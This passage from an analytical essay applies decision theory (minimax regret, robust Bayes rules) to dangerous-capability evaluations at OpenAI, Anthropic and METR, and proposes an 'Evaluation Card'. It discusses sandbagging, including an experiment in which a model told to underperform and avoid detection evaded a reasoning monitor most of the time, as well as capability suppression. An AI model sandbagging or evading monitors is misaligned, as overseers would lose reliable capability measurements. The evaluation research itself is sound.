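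The losses from that caution add up over many decisions. Suppose a regulator restricts 100 models with unresolved ranges, and two of them are above the threshold. The 98 unnecessary restrictions produce a loss of 98, whereas releasing all 100 models would have produced a loss of 20. Restricting them all gives the smaller loss only if at least ten are above the threshold. A loss of 1 may also understate the harm a restriction does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks on its GPT-6 Astra model may slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

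The developer could reduce its largest expected regret from 1 to 10/11 by restricting the model at random with probability 10/11, but few people would accept leaving a dangerous release to chance. Giving one user in eleven unrestricted access would be no better, since a single user might do all the damage.

### Robust Bayesian regret rules

Minimax regret, as described so far, treats the pass rate as exact. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, describe a *robust Bayes regret rule* that also allows for sampling error. They developed it for central banks, which have to set interest rates without being able to identify exactly how the economy will respond. Adapted to the running example, with 400 runs and the same limits on s and f, it has four steps:

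1. Draw a pass rate from its posterior.
2. Calculate the range of θ for that pass rate.
3. Record the largest regret that each action could cause within the range.
4. Repeat many times, average the results for each action and choose the action with the lower average.

The average worst-case regret is almost exactly 1 for restriction and 9.8 for release, so the developer restricts the model. Release has the higher regret because about 98% of the draws are above 0.35 and so allow θ to exceed 0.50. The developer could release a model that passed fewer than about 32% of 400 runs. With unlimited runs, that threshold would rise to 35%, so more testing helps a little by reducing sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the bias.

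Kitagawa and Martinalli also consider a rule called *posterior Gamma-minimax*, which minimizes the worst-case expected loss instead of regret. In the running example, the two rules give the same answer because the right decision always has zero loss. They can differ when even the best decision has some loss, because regret excludes that unavoidable loss.

In simulations based on US monetary policy, Kitagawa and Martinalli tested a policymaker who treats the estimates as exact, much like a developer who reads a 40% pass rate as a 40% success rate. This policymaker's median expected regret was almost eight times that of one using an ordinary Bayes rule in one setting and three times in another. This is a good reason to take uncertainty into account, but the comparison doesn't show how well the robust rules perform.

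A developer who uses a set of priors must also decide when to look for the worst one. It can choose a complete plan before the test, judging each plan by its worst prior, or wait for the result and then guard against the worst prior for that result. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example in which these approaches lead to opposite decisions.

In Lim's example, an official must approve or reject a policy, whatever a study finds. The policy's effect is equally likely to be harmful, between −3 and −1, or beneficial, between 1 and 3. The official is also sure that the harm and the benefit would be the same size on average, so if the harmful effect would be −2, the beneficial one would be 2. Approval therefore has an average effect of zero under every prior in the set and is no worse than rejection.

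Now suppose the study correctly shows the direction of the effect 80% of the time, and the official looks for the worst prior after each result. After a bad result, the worst prior has effects of size 3, and approval has an expected loss of 1.8. After a good result, the worst prior has effects of size 1, and approval has an expected gain of 0.6. The average over the two results is a loss of 0.6, so the official rejects the policy. No single prior has effects of both sizes, so this average combines beliefs that the official never held together.

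Lim proves that waiting for the result before deciding is consistent with the original set of priors only if that set has a particular structure. A set that allows every prior on the bias within its limits, separately for each pass rate, has this structure. An assumption that links different pass rates, such as that suppression averages 0.15 across all the scores the model might have received, can break it. A developer that makes such an assumption should choose its decision rule before the test.

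### GPT-6 Astra and two Critical thresholds

OpenAI's response to Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026 resembled minimax regret. A model reaches the Critical cyber level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

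To support that conclusion, OpenAI had to show that Astra's successes were real, meaning that f was low. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers may have leaked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. So OpenAI built a test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Its experts also had Astra work on a browser and an operating system, without being allowed to give it any ideas.

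Astra found unknown flaws in both targets and built working attacks. Its first success against the browser, after 29 hours, was on a version without some of the usual protections, but it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Leaked answers can't easily explain successes like these, because nobody had published the flaws. Suppression wouldn't weaken the argument either, since it would only mean that Astra was even more capable.

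To make the designation, OpenAI had to generalize from successes on a few targets to "many", and outside test results suggest that this involved some judgement. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, and Astra solved none of the lab's seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI also concluded that Astra had not reached the Critical level for biology, which concerns help with highly dangerous new threats. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, and the closest result was 0.528 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. OpenAI's conclusion depends on s being low.

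OpenAI checked one possible cause of suppression by testing a version of Astra trained not to refuse requests. On the three tests for which OpenAI gives a separate score, this version did about as well as the ordinary one, so refusals probably weren't lowering the scores much. But OpenAI describes all its capability scores as lower bounds, and found that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a loss of about 19% of its correct answers. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors.

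That experiment shows that the monitor couldn't have ruled out sandbagging on the biology tests. It isn't evidence that Astra did sandbag on them, because the model was following instructions in the experiment. If OpenAI had applied minimax regret to biology with no limit on suppression, it would have had to treat Astra as Critical there too. OpenAI must have assumed that suppression was too small to matter, but it didn't publish a figure for it.

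OpenAI was more cautious about the lower biology level, High. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as passes. OpenAI used the 90% score. Leaving out the refused questions would have given 86%. The 63% and 90% scores are Manski's bounds for missing outcomes, and choosing the upper one means treating an unresolved case as dangerous.

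### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic distinguishes between help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and the ability to replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones (CB-2). According to *Section 2*, a reader's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold because it could give specific, actionable information. This finding, like OpenAI's on cyber, depends mostly on the successes being real.

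Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 depends on the model's failures, including weaknesses it shared with an earlier model. The shared weaknesses are weaker evidence than they may seem, because both models would show them if Anthropic tested both with the same inadequate scaffold or if both held back for the same reason. To support the conclusion, Anthropic would need to show that the weaknesses persist under different elicitation.

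Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, and MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for it. The reviewers pointed out how much the assessment relied on tests run by people. As far as they knew, Anthropic had introduced its most recent automated CB-2 test in May, with an earlier model.

The wording of the threshold also matters. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic, in what it calls a clarification, changed the CB-2 definition from assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing to being able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. If the new wording is more demanding, then given the same test results, it would take more suppression to hide a model that meets the threshold. In the running example with no false passes, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 would raise the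 tipping point from 0.20 to 0.33.

### METR's assurances from OpenAI

METR, an outside evaluator, faced the same problem in August 2025 when it assessed whether GPT-5 posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. Suppression could have produced a reassuring result. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two sources of evidence against suppression. An AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

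In a later evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed its key assumptions alongside OpenAI's assurances that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or trained the model in ways that would encourage it to hide relevant information.

These statements are useful because OpenAI knows things about the training that can't be learned from test scores. But METR has to assume that OpenAI is honest and understands the effects of its training. A developer can accidentally teach a model to underperform and truthfully say that it never meant to. For GPT-5, the review of the model's reasoning was a partial check for accidental training of this kind. It would be a weaker check on Astra, given how well that model hid deliberate errors when told to. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

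### What to put on an Evaluation Card

All of these organizations relied on some assumption about bias, and readers often have to work out what it was. Jo and Wilson propose an *Evaluation Card*, a form on which evaluators document and justify the assumptions behind a score. They start with what capability means. For a program that detects a rare disease, this is fairly clear. Among the patients doctors will use it on, it should find the disease when it is present and avoid false alarms. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its evaluators have to write down what they mean by capability.

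Two evaluators can seem to contradict each other if they don't say what they mean by capability. OpenAI treats its test scores as a lower bound on capability, because better elicitation might raise them. METR treated its benchmark estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a rough upper bound, because AI agents rarely do as well in real work as they do on benchmarks. Both can be right, because OpenAI means what the model could do under the best conditions and METR means what it would achieve in practice.

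For the running example, a completed card might look like this:

| Entry | What the evaluators write |
|---|---|
| Meaning of capability | The share of runs the model would pass if fully elicited, trying, without leaked answers or cheating, and correctly graded |
| Elicitation | One scaffold and three prompts, with no extra training |
| Observed pass rate | 0.40 from 400 runs, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.45 |
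| Bias ranges | s from 0 to 0.3 and f from 0 to 0.1, with the evidence for each limit |
| Resulting range for θ | 0.33 to 0.57, or 0.29 to 0.63 with sampling error |
| Tipping point for a threshold of 0.50 | s = 0.20 + f |
| Assumptions nobody can check from the scores | The model didn't withhold more than the limit on s allows, and no untried scaffold would recover more than that |
| Decision rule, chosen before the test | Minimax regret, so restrict if the range includes values above 0.50 |
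| Decision | Restrict, and review if new data lower the limit on s to 0.2 |

The elicitation entry lets readers judge whether the limit on suppression is plausible. A limit of 0.3 is harder to believe if the evaluators tried three prompts than if they trained the model extensively on worked examples. The entry should also list failed attempts to raise the score, because a score that stays the same across many set-ups is better evidence of a ceiling than a score from one.

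Developers could add tipping points to their existing reports with very little extra work. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 45% with refusals counted as passes, below the threshold of 54%. If each answer is either right or wrong and no passes are false, the true rate would reach the threshold if causes other than refusals had suppressed 16% of would-be passes. That is not implausible, since Astra lost about 19% of its passes on a different test when told to underperform. OpenAI's decision didn't depend on this test, because Astra was above the High threshold on three others, but the tipping point makes the small margin easy to see.

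A developer can still fill in the card with limits that suit its own interests, so the evaluators should have to give evidence for each limit. If the only support for a limit is the developer's word, as with some of METR's assumptions, the evaluators should record on the card who gave the assurance and what that person was in a position to know.
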